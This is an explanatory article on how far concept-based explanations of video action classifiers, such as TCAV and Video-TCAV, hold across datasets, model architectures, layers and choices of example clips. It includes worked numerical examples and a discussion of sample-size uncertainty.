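# How far concept-based explanations of video classifiers hold across datasets and model architectures

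## What would make a concept-based explanation of a video classifier general?

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "playing tennis", "mowing lawn" or "shaking hands". It predicts the label with the highest score. Most research concerns human actions. *SMART-Vision*, a survey by AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025), distinguishes this task, action classification, from finding when, or when and where, an action happens in a longer video. The network's output doesn't include reasons for the prediction, and nobody can work them out by inspecting its millions of weights. A concept-based explanation tries to supply reasons in human terms by naming concepts and stating how much each one affects the output. A concept is a recognisable property, object, movement or event, such as a racket, a bending back or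 a hand dropping an object, that a researcher can locate in the network's internal activations or score in the video.

A concept-based explanation always comes from a particular network, dataset and set of example clips. For example, someone might find, using one network and perhaps thirty clips from one dataset, that a moving racket matters for "playing tennis". That could be true of video classifiers in general, of this one network, or only of those thirty clips. Anyone who wants to rely on the explanation for the next version of the classifier, or for footage from another source, needs to know which.

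### How the two families of network read a clip

The simplest way to classify a video is to run an image network on single frames and average the predictions. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* that averaging discards the order of the frames, so such a model cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it. The two families of network relevant here both process many frames at once.

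A 3D convolutional network extends the standard image network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture and records how well each spot matches. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) describe the extension to video in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*. The clip becomes a solid block of voxels (each a colour at a point in space and time), and the filters gain a third dimension. This lets a filter respond to an edge that moves left, whereas an image filter can respond only to the edge. Later layers combine the matches of earlier ones over larger regions and longer stretches of time. Kay and colleagues used a variant of C3D, an early network of this type, with eight convolutional layers and an input of 16 frames, or 0.64 seconds. It classifies a ten-second clip one 16-frame piece at a time and averages the scores, so no concept inside the network can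 last longer than 0.64 seconds.

A video transformer, such as Video Swin or VideoMAE, cuts the clip into small space-time patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then recomputes every token as a weighted mixture of others. The weights, called attention, depend on the content of the tokens, so a patch showing a ball can draw directly on a patch showing a racket several frames earlier. VideoMAE relates all patches to one another, while Video Swin relates only those within a local window and shifts the windows between layers. Each layer runs several attention units, or heads, in parallel. Different heads pick up different information, according to studies cited in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024), so an explainer has more places to look for concepts.

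### What the common datasets demand

A network learns whatever is enough to classify its training clips, so the dataset limits what an explanation can contain. The half-dozen datasets that recur in this literature differ widely in what a network must learn to classify their clips.

KTH is the plainest dataset. Its official page, *Recognition of human actions*, describes 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping before uniform backgrounds, at a resolution of 160 by 120 pixels. With no scenery or objects to go by, a classifier has to label the action from the body. But KTH has only six classes, and by 2011 it left little room for improvement. *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which 12 of 21 systems scored above 90% on KTH.

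Kuehne and colleagues introduced HMDB51, a collection of short clips from films and the web, as a harder test than older datasets such as UCF Sports, which covers nine sports. They had people mark 14 joint positions in UCF Sports clips. A classifier given the joints from single frames was more than 98% accurate, so it did not need motion to tell the sports apart. On ten HMDB51 classes, a similar procedure was 35% accurate, compared with 54% for features computed from motion across the whole clip.

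UCF101 (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) consists of YouTube clips, many of them of sports. Each class contains 25 groups of four to seven clips, and the clips within a group may share a background or an actor. A still frame is often enough to classify a clip. In the 2017 tests by Kay and colleagues, a network that averaged its predictions over 25 separate frames scored 84.2% on UCF101 and 51.0% on HMDB51. Later networks have beaten both figures, but the gap suggests that still frames are more useful for classifying UCF101, even if HMDB51's small training set accounts for some of it.

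Kinetics is much larger and takes every clip from a different YouTube video. The original release had 400 classes, and Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2019) extended it to 700 classes and about 650,000 clips in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*. Its actions mostly occur in their usual settings, such as swimming in pools, so a network can guess the action from the scene. *IntegralAction* (2020) contrasts it with Mimetics, a test set of 713 clips in which people perform 50 of the same actions mostly out of context. Classes within Kinetics also differ from one another. Kay and colleagues compared a network that received only still frames with one that received only optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel. The flow network was 5.3 times as accurate as the still-frame network on "rock scissors paper", but on "making a sandwich" the ratio rounded to zero. An explanation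 of one Kinetics class may therefore apply poorly to another.

For Something-Something, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, reversed the usual procedure by writing the labels first, as templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]". They then paid people to film these actions with objects of their own choice. The templates come in groups of similar actions, and some groups include a pretended version, such as pretending to poke something alongside actually poking it. The label therefore depends on order and motion, and recognising the object or the position of the hand is not enough. The second version, SSv2, is now the usual choice.

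Breakfast is a dataset of cooking videos that last from 30 seconds to a few minutes, according to a catalogue entry (VidalMata, Scheirer and colleagues, 2024, *Breakfast Actions*). It is used for two tasks, assigning a whole video to one of ten activities and finding the 48 smaller action units within the videos (Serre Lab, *The Breakfast actions dataset*). C3D's 16 frames cover a small fraction of each video.

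| Dataset | Classes | Clips | Length | Size according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 2,391 | about 4 s | KTH |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 6,766 | 1 s or more | Kuehne and colleagues |
| UCF101 | 101 | 13,320 | 7 s on average | Soomro and colleagues |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | about 10 s | Kay and colleagues |
| SSv2 | 174 | 220,847 | 2–6 s in the first version | Kowal and colleagues; Goyal and colleagues |
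| Breakfast | 10 | about 1,700 | 30 s to a few minutes | VidalMata and colleagues |

### Heatmaps and concepts

The older way to explain a classifier is a heatmap, which colours the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, to a Video Swin network trained on Kinetics-400. The heatmap highlighted the moving rackets in one "playing tennis" clip, but in another it highlighted the court and not the players. Each heatmap describes only one clip, so someone would have to check a great many clips to support a claim about the whole class.

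Heatmaps also show which region mattered but not why. Hiley and colleagues observe that a viewer cannot easily tell whether a region mattered because of its appearance or its motion. Saha and colleagues give the example of picking an object up and placing it down, where the two actions can have exactly the same frames in reverse order.

For their alternative, Video-TCAV, Saha and colleagues gathered 25 to 30 clips for each concept, including a still racket (one image repeated to make a video) and a racket in motion. For each concept they found a concept activation vector, the direction in a layer's activation space that separates the concept's clips from other clips. They then counted for how many of 30 tennis clips that direction had a positive effect on the tennis score. In the network's final layer, the moving racket was important to the tennis class and the still racket was not. This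 result describes a class and separates appearance from movement, which the heatmap could not do. However, it comes from only one class and one network, and they called for experiments on other models.

Video-TCAV explains a trained network without changing it. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to score concepts such as "racket" first and then predict the class from those scores.

An explanation from any method can be plausible without being faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes. A heatmap that neatly outlines the racket will look convincing even if the network relied on the court. The usual check is to delete the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls; if the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly. Hiley and colleagues report the objection that an image full of holes is unlike anything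 in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. The proposed remedy is to retrain the network on the damaged images. Surprisingly, the retrained networks still classified reliably with very little of the image left. Kowal and colleagues remove concepts instead of pixels by blanking the matching activations, once from most to least important and once in reverse. The same objection applies, because blanked activations may be just as unlike what the later layers received in training. Comparing the two runs helps, though, because both involve blanking and only the order differs.

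### Three claims under one word

To say that an explanation "generalises" can mean any of these:

- The method runs elsewhere: somebody can apply the same procedure to another network or dataset and get an output.
- The same concepts are present elsewhere, in the sense that a researcher can find them or put them to use there.
- The same concepts matter elsewhere: they affect the other classifier's output to a similar degree.

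Suppose a researcher has a "racket" concept from network A, a video transformer trained on Kinetics, and knows that it matters there for "playing tennis". She then turns to network B, a 3D convolutional network trained on the same clips. She cannot reuse the concept's vector in B, because its numbers are tied to the coordinates of one layer of A. She can still apply the method to B by running the racket clips and a control set of unrelated clips through it, then fitting a new dividing plane to obtain a new vector.

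This reveals almost nothing about B because, as Saha and colleagues note, the fitting procedure returns a vector even when the two sets of clips do not separate well. To show that B has a racket concept, the researcher must show that the vector picks out racket clips not used in the fitting, or at least that it does better than vectors from random clips. The vector may fail this test because a racket is thin and fast, and B may work at a resolution that reduces it to a blur.

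If the vector passes, B's activations carry information about rackets, but B may not use it. For example, if the colour and lines of the court are enough to tell tennis from the other 399 classes, removing the racket concept will not change the tennis score.

Changing the dataset creates the same gaps. UCF101 has a class called "Tennis Swing", so the researcher can run UCF101 clips through network A unchanged. This makes UCF101 a probe dataset (the videos used to produce the explanation) and tests whether the finding holds on new footage. Or she can train a new network on UCF101 and explain that one. The second test is much harsher because no other action in UCF101 takes place on a tennis court, so the new network could recognize tennis without the racket even if network A could not. HMDB51 has no tennis class, so she could look for rackets in the activations but could not test whether they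 matter for tennis. On KTH, the method would still produce vectors and scores even though no clip contains a racket.

A concept discovery method can work on several models without finding the same concepts in each. Kowal and colleagues ran one method on four video transformers, and it worked on all of them. It found concepts that followed hands in three of the models, but not in the fourth, which had been trained to track objects in computer-generated scenes.

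Each claim depends on the ones before it. A concept can matter in a network only if the network contains it, and establishing either point requires a method that runs. Success at an early step, however, is no evidence for the later ones. Importance is also hard to compare because each method defines its importance score differently. If one method gives the racket a score of 0.6 in one network and another method gives it 0.3 in a second, the scores do not show that the racket matters twice as much in the first. It is safer to compare rankings of concepts, or drops in accuracy under the same removal test.

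### Why video makes this harder than images

Methods that discover concepts in photographs first cut each picture into regions or crops, then group similar ones. Kowal and colleagues point out that video has exponentially more possible segments, since every region can also start, stop and change shape over time. No method can try them all, so each uses a rule for cutting. Some group pixels into connected space-time regions, called supervoxels, while others group the network's own features into tubelets. Two studies may therefore report different concepts, even for similar networks, because they cut the clips differently.

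Labels are also scarce. Nobody has a list of the concepts a video network might use, and even with one, marking them frame by frame would be slow. Saha and colleagues instead used YOLO-v7, an object detector that recognises 80 kinds of object. They checked its output by hand and, for the moving concepts, made sure that each clip followed a single racket without jumping to another player's. The detector has categories for rackets and balls but not for a backhand or for letting go of something, so a concept list built this way leans towards things that a photograph could show.

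The concepts that most need testing are those that no single frame can show. For the SSv2 class "dropping something into something", the most important concept that Kowal and colleagues found in VideoMAE covers the object until it is released, then both the object and its container. Reversing the frames would make it a different event. To look for this concept in a second network, a researcher has to match regions across time, including the moment at which they change. A network that reads 16 frames at a time may represent only part of the concept. A network trained on UCF101 may never have had to learn it, because many of that dataset's labels can be identified from still frames.

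## How are concepts built from example clips?

An analyst who wants to know whether a classifier relies on rackets to classify videos can define "racket" by collecting clips that show one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for a method they named testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They developed it for photographs, but the arithmetic is the same for clips. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels or appear in its training data.

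### From clips to a vector

The analyst gathers an example set, say 30 clips of a moving racket, and a control set of unrelated clips. She runs both through the network and records the activations in one layer she chooses. Each clip's activations form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues flatten the grid of activations into a single list. She then trains a linear classifier, which fits a flat boundary to separate the racket clips from the control clips. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the racket clips.

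Suppose there are only two activations, *a* and *b*, and the three racket clips are at (5, 4), (7, 3) and (4, 6), while the three control clips are at (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). The closest points of the two groups are (1, 1) and (5, 4), which are 5 apart. A support vector machine, a common linear classifier, puts its boundary halfway between these points, at right angles to the line that joins them. The CAV is therefore the vector from (1, 1) to (5, 4), which is (4, 3), divided by its length of 5, or (0.8, 0.6).

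*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists several other methods, including subtracting the average of the control points from the average of the example points. For the six clips above, this gives (0.81, 0.58), almost the same direction.

### From a vector to a score

To find out whether the concept affects the prediction, the analyst takes clips of the class she is studying, here "playing tennis". For each one she works out whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise or lower the tennis score. This rate of change is the directional derivative:

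S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations that clip x produces in the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the tennis score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation, and v is the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of tennis clips for which S is positive.

To continue the example, let the later layers compute the tennis score as h = 3a − b²/2. The gradient is then (3, −b), and S = 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × b = 2.4 − 0.6b. Five tennis clips might come out like this:

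| Tennis clip (a, b) | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | (3, −1) | 1.8 |
| (5, 2) | (3, −2) | 1.2 |
| (6, 3) | (3, −3) | 0.6 |
| (4, 5) | (3, −5) | −0.6 |
| (5, 6) | (3, −6) | −1.2 |

Three of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every clip towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes almost every clip away, and 0.5 is neutral.

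The score ignores the size of S. If the three positive values were 0.001, the score would still be 0.6. Schnoor and colleagues show that this makes the score unreliable for concepts whose true effect is close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of S for many clips at once. Collecting more examples makes the CAV steadier but doesn't stop the sign from flipping. They propose counting each clip on a graded scale instead of as yes or no, so that a value near zero counts as about a half.

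The derivatives show whether the network uses the concept. Schnoor and colleagues note that the linear classifier's accuracy in separating examples from controls shows whether the layer encodes the concept at all. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on held-out images for each layer of an image network. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, whereas objects and people became easier to separate in later layers.

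### Ruling out chance

Since even random groups of clips yield a CAV, a single score proves little. The score can also depend heavily on the controls. Suppose the control clip at (1, 0) had been at (1, 6). The closest points would then be (1, 6) and (4, 6), the CAV would be (1, 0), and S would be 3 for every tennis clip, raising the score from 0.6 to 1.0. With 30 clips in each set, changing one clip has much less effect, but the score still depends on which controls are chosen.

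Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so its scores should average near 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are several tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. In the layers where the CAVs passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

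The test is two-sided, so a concept that reliably lowers the class score also passes. Because the test varies only the controls, it can't show whether thirty different racket clips would have given a different result.

To distinguish a concept from similar ones, Kim and colleagues offer a variant called relative TCAV, which uses those other concepts as the controls. To test stripes, for example, the analyst trains the classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. This removes whatever the three have in common, such as being textures. However, the score then depends on which controls are chosen, so a relative score of 0.9 for stripes against dots and mesh is not comparable with one for stripes against horses and grass.

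None of this shows that the score reflects what the network relies on. To test that, Kim and colleagues built a case where they knew the answer. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on the caption would lose accuracy and one that relied on the picture would not. The TCAV scores for picture and caption closely followed these accuracies. When 50 people tried to judge from heatmaps which of the two was more important, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is good evidence for TCAV on photographs, though the captions were an unusually clear-cut concept.

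### Still and moving rackets

Kim and colleagues suggested video as a next step. An early attempt, *Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), used one concept for its video input, strong facial expressions as opposed to a resting face. For actions, the difficulty is to make clips that isolate a concept. With photographs one can crop out the object, but a moving object changes place and size from frame to frame. (Methods that find concepts automatically by segmenting the video, such as the one in *Spatial Temporal Concept Based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (2023), avoid choosing clips by hand.)

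Video-TCAV, the method of Saha and colleagues, leaves the cropping to the YOLO-v7 object detector. They set aside some of the "playing tennis" videos in the Kinetics-400 test set and ran the detector on every frame. They kept the detections of people, tennis rackets and balls as concepts, and used the other detections for random sets. From these they made the still and moving clips:

- A still clip repeats a crop from one frame for three minutes.
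- A moving clip joins crops of the same person or object from consecutive frames. The crops differ in size, so they took the largest as the size of the video and centred the smaller ones on a padded background.

The random concept was 30 clips drawn from the whole collection, including some unrelated to tennis, such as dining and dancing. Saha and colleagues computed the scores in three layers of the Video Swin network. All scores are relative because each CAV separates one concept from all the others in the same comparison.

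The still concepts' scores were hard to distinguish from those of the random concept, especially in the early layers, and the random concept kept some importance even in the last layer. If a still racket carried most of the information needed for classification, it should have scored clearly higher than a random set.

In the early layers, the moving concepts behaved much the same way, though they were somewhat easier to tell from the random concept. In the later layers they were clearly more important than the random concept, which had almost no importance in the last layer. Saha and colleagues also repeated the test with 10 other random sets. The moving concepts passed the t-test at the 0.05 level, but vectors trained to separate one random set from another did not.

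The all-or-nothing result in the last layer comes from directly comparing the still and moving versions of the same concept. The moving version scored higher in most layers, by a margin that grew with depth, but the last-layer result is less decisive than it sounds. When a comparison contains only two sets, one CAV is the reverse of the other. If a small step along one raises the tennis score, the same step along the other lowers it, so the two concepts' scores must add up to 1. A score of 0 for the still racket then means that making a clip more like a frozen racket lowers the tennis score, not that the look of a racket is irrelevant. The separate comparisons with random clips are better evidence, because there a higher score for a moving concept didn't force a lower score for the still one.

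### What the tennis result supports

Even for this one network, the concept may not be "moving racket". A video of one repeated image is very unlike anything in Kinetics, so part of the difference between still and moving clips may come from how unusual the still ones are. The padding may also contribute, since its width changes from frame to frame only in the moving clips. Moving crops of an unrelated object, made with the same padding, would be a useful control. If they raised the tennis score as much as the racket did, the concept would be closer to "something moves" than to "a racket moves".

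The clips also come from videos of the class under study. A crop around a racket contains bits of the court and the player's arm, and the CAV can encode these too. The still crops share this flaw, so it doesn't explain why the moving ones did better. It matters more when the concept is reused elsewhere, because a racket cropped from badminton or from a shop display would lack the court.

A direction that seems to represent movement may actually represent a series of positions, since a racket that swings to the left is also in a different place in each frame. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) raise this problem in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*. To separate movement from position, they made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background. They spread the starting points widely enough, including off the screen, that the ball was equally likely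 to be at any visible spot in every frame. A direction that responds only to the ball's position then has the same average activation in every frame. If its activation instead rises and falls with, say, the ball's speed, the direction must use more than one frame.

Li and colleagues found directions for motion in three video transformers (VideoMAE, V-JEPA2 and TimeSformer) and, as expected, none in an image network. So a network such as Video Swin plausibly has one too. But training a CAV on moving crops doesn't guarantee finding it, since a linear classifier will use differences in position as readily as differences in motion.

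The detector's fixed list of objects also limits which concepts can be tested. Saha and colleagues suggest that text-to-video models could generate concept clips from written descriptions, which might avoid this limit.

No later study appears to have run Video-TCAV on a second action classifier, despite their call for such tests. The nearest thing is a check on the pattern across layers. Ponbagavathi, Seibold and Roitberg (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer*, distorted clips in two ways. One changed the appearance of the frames by blurring, cropping or recolouring them, and the other changed their order by reversing, shuffling or dropping them. At each layer they measured how far the activations moved in response, and calculated the share due to the change in order:

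R = T / (T + S)

In this formula, T is the response to changes in order and S is the response to changes in appearance. Each is rescaled to range from 0 to 1 across the network's layers. R was averaged over six datasets, with 500 clips from each, for four families of video transformer.

R was highest towards the final layers in all four models. It rose gradually in VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2.1, which learn from video alone, but first fell and then recovered in ViCLIP and InternVideo2, which also learn from text. Four other models showed the same two patterns. This makes it more likely that the tennis result reflects a common property of video transformers, which is that order and motion matter more in the later layers.

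But Ponbagavathi and colleagues measured how the activations change, not how that change affects any class's score. Their result bears on whether a layer contains information about order, whereas the TCAV score is about whether that information matters for the tennis class. They also warn that blurring a clip and reversing it are not equally severe, so R is useful only for comparing layers. No one has tested whether "moving racket" would score higher than "still racket" in VideoMAE, let alone in a 3D convolutional network.

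### TCAV on lecture videos

TCAV has also been used in education. In *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser (2026) wanted to predict when students pause, rewind or skip in lecture videos, because the material may be hard to follow at those points. They had 77 million recorded actions on 1,641 videos from 66 courses.

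The model has two parts. Large pretrained models, which stay unchanged, turn the frames, transcript and slide text of a 20-second segment into lists of numbers called embeddings. A small neural network then uses the embeddings to predict whether the segment is in the top 5% of its video for an action such as pausing. When given one top-5% segment and one other segment, the small network ranks the top-5% segment higher about 74% of the time for pausing and about 76% for rewinding.

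Glandorf and colleagues had to adapt TCAV for this task. Their concepts were 15 features that are important in the theory of multimedia learning, such as a visible formula, the instructor's head in the picture or someone writing on the slide. Most of these are hard to isolate in a crop, so the researchers left the segments whole and had GPT-5 label 6,000 of them for every feature, at a cost of about $150. The segments with a feature served as its example set and those without it as the control set. This avoids the artificial clips of Video-TCAV, but a feature's vector may also capture other things that often appear with the feature. For example, if formulas mostly appear on crowded slides, the "formula" vector will partly represent how crowded the slide is.

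Two of the features, visual complexity and the overlap between speech and slides, are measured on a scale from 1 to 5. A yes-or-no classifier doesn't suit them, so Glandorf and colleagues fitted a linear regression and used its weights as the CAV. They also counted a segment in favour of a concept if the prediction was more sensitive to that concept than to a random one, whereas Kim and colleagues compare the sensitivity with zero. They repeated the procedure 25 times with different splits of the data and corrected for testing 150 combinations of concept and layer.

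Every feature had a significant score with at least one type of embedding. Visual breakpoints (slide changes and cuts) scored close to 1 for pausing with all the input embeddings. Many other scores were also close to 0 or 1, and Glandorf and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network has only two possible answers. It could also be because a small network is close to linear. If the tennis score in the earlier example had been a weighted sum such as 3a − b, its gradient would have been the same for every clip, and the TCAV score could only have been 0 or 1. Extreme scores from such a network don't mean that the concepts have large effects.

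The "formula" concept raised the prediction of pausing in the embedding of the transcript but lowered it in the embedding of the slide text, even though the videos, labels and prediction task were the same. The slide text alone was barely better than chance at predicting pauses, so its score deserves less weight. Still, the reversal shows that a concept's importance score can depend heavily on which representation the analyst uses.

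The labels also need some caution. GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with human coders on nine of the 15 features, but only at chance level on "semantic breakpoint", the point where a speaker moves on to something new. Glandorf and colleagues kept that feature, but its vector doesn't represent what the human coders meant by it.

The study explains the small network but doesn't show what the large models underneath rely on. It does show that TCAV can run on a very different video task once the concepts, controls and vote are changed. It shares no concept with the tennis study, so it can't show that a concept found in one video model exists or matters in another. Glandorf and colleagues tested their predictions on academic fields left out of training, and most held up well. They didn't test the concept scores this way, so a formula might matter for pausing in mathematics but not in management.

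## Would other example clips give a different explanation?

The tennis study and the lecture study each took their concepts from a single collection of videos, so neither can show how much its result depends on that collection. Testing this requires keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the data used to explain it. The best experiments of this kind test explanations of image networks, so they show which problems could occur with video networks but not how common those problems are.

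### One classifier explained with two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) twice explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, first with 19,733 photographs from the ADE20k collection and then with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections come with labels for objects and their parts.

The first of the three methods they tried predicts the network's output from the objects labelled in each photograph and reports the objects with the largest weights. For "hockey arena", the top concepts with ADE20k included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", a dog was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

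The second method, NetDissect, labels each neuron (a single unit of the network) with the concept that activates it most. About half of the 123 neurons got very different labels from the two datasets (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only seven of the 69 neurons in the appendix responded strongly to both of their labels, so few of the differences can be explained by a neuron responding to two concepts.

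The third method was TCAV. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts with each dataset and compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was below 0.1. Two random directions in a layer of this size, 512 activations, usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09, so many of the pairs were hardly more alike than chance. Even so, given one photograph with the concept and one without, the vectors ranked the one with the concept higher about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. A vector can therefore do well on held-out examples and still differ greatly from another vector for the same concept.

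This is limited evidence against TCAV because the comparison was between vectors, not TCAV scores. Many directions can separate the same two groups, and two of them could still give similar scores. Some of the difference may also be noise, which one could measure by fitting vectors to two separate halves of ADE20k. The changed lists of top concepts are more direct evidence that the explanation depends on the data, though the method behind them measures only which objects correlate with a prediction, not which ones cause it.

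Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is what the photographs contain. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. Video datasets differ at least as much. A "hand" concept built from SSv2, where people film themselves handling objects, could easily differ from one built from Kinetics.

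### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its bathtub" depends on the network being able to recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a pretrained image network. They scored each classifier by average precision, which measures how well it ranks images that show the concept above those that don't, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

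The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a second test, on bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts that best explained it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Tennis courts and roller coasters were easy, but the hardest concepts in the explanations examined were mostly things that fill little of a picture or vary a lot in appearance, such as cups, doorframes and sculptures.

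The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because the scene network had adjusted all its weights to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed features. Still, a network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs probably doesn't infer bathrooms from bathtubs. The same concern applies to tennis, where a court may be much easier to recognise than a racket.

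People also struggle with long lists of concepts. In the same study, 100 online participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. With a list of eight concepts, they found 72% of those present and took about 17 seconds per image, while with 32 they found 57% and took 46 seconds. They guessed correctly about 64% of the time regardless of list length, compared with 60% for another 25 participants who saw only example images. Individual results varied too widely for this gap to mean much. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. The limit may be lower for video, since viewers would have to watch for events as well as objects, but that is a guess.

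### What can move a concept vector

The t-test of Kim and colleagues accounts for variation between random batches of controls, but not for the kind of control used. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that this choice matters for a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They wanted vectors for features that doctors look for, such as irregular blood vessels. When the controls were random skin images, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When the controls were images that lacked the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

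But the vectors for regular and irregular vessels, which should have pointed in different directions, then became more similar to each other than to the vectors for other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this was because the two concepts shared the same controls. If so, both vectors may have mostly represented the presence of visible vessels. The TCAV scores looked sensible and mostly agreed across layers, yet Nicolson and colleagues concluded that nobody could interpret them.

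The same thing could happen with rackets. A classifier can use anything sporty to tell racket clips from clips of people dining, but it would need something specific to tennis to tell them from badminton clips. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of controls as rather arbitrary and shows that a CAV can depend on it strongly. Researchers have also shown how to manipulate TCAV scores deliberately, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that Video-TCAV may have the same weakness.

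The choice of layer can also change the explanation. Suppose a later layer squares an activation from an earlier one. Raising the earlier activation from 1 to 2 raises the later one by 3 (from 1 to 4), but raising it from 2 to 3 raises the later one by 5 (from 4 to 9). No fixed step in the later layer therefore matches a step of 1 in the earlier one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a fixed match exists only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

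The layers usually agree on whether a concept raises or lowers a class score. Nicolson and colleagues rated this agreement from 0 (the layers split evenly) to 1 (all layers agree). The average was 0.87 across 16 concepts and six classes in an ImageNet network, and 14% of the ratings were 0.5 or lower. On *Elements*, their dataset of simple coloured shapes, layers sometimes contradicted each other sharply. For example, the concept "cross" raised the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lowered it in the next, though the vectors were more than 93% accurate in both.

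To reduce variation between layers, *GCAV* (2025) merges a concept's vectors from several layers into one, and it reports much less variation as a result. For video, however, a single merged vector could hide real changes between layers. In the tennis study, for example, the moving racket became more important in deeper layers.

The tennis and lecture vectors may also encode other things that appear alongside their concepts. Nicolson and colleagues showed this problem by training a network on a version of *Elements* in which only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which is not defined by colour. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it was probably not relying on red. Instead, its "red" vector pointed partly towards triangles. *ICON decomposition*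 (2026) still lists this mixing of correlated concepts among the main weaknesses of CAVs. In broadcast footage, a racket vector could also encode the movement of a camera that follows the ball.

Finally, a vector can depend on where the concept appears in its training examples. For a convolutional layer, Nicolson and colleagues reshaped the CAV to the layer's grid and measured its length at each location. Vectors trained on stripes at the left of the image had most of their length at the left. In a video network the grid also has a time dimension, so a vector trained on clips in which the racket swings halfway through might respond mainly to the middle frames. In Video-TCAV's moving crops, the racket is centred and fills much of the frame, whereas in a real tennis clip it is small and usually off to one side.

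One remedy for photographs is to flip the examples at random. In the melanoma study, this made a vector for dark picture borders more accurate, but the vector's length was still concentrated on one side. Flipping is riskier with clips, because mirroring a clip reverses the direction of its movement and playing it backwards can change the action.

### How much thirty clips can show

Published explanations of video networks use few clips. Video-TCAV used 25 to 30 clips for each concept and 30 videos of the class being explained. *Spatial Temporal Concept Based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* used 200 clips per class for its supervoxel method, and Kowal and colleagues used 30 clips in total to discover concepts in video transformers.

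Suppose that a small step towards "moving racket" raises the tennis score in 21 of 30 tennis videos, giving a TCAV score of 0.7. If the 30 are a random sample of tennis videos, the standard error of the score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084

For a score of 0.7 on 30 videos, the 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 0.54 to 0.86. For a score of 0.6, it would run from 0.42 to 0.78, which includes the neutral value of 0.5. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because if the true share of positive videos were 0.9, all 30 would still come out positive about 4% of the time. Estimating a score of 0.7 to within 0.05 would take more than 300 videos.

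This matters most when somebody compares networks. Suppose the moving racket scores 0.7 in one network and 0.5 in another, each tested on its own 30 videos. The standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so the 0.2 gap could easily be due to chance. Running the same videos through both networks makes the comparison more precise, but many published scores come from different videos.

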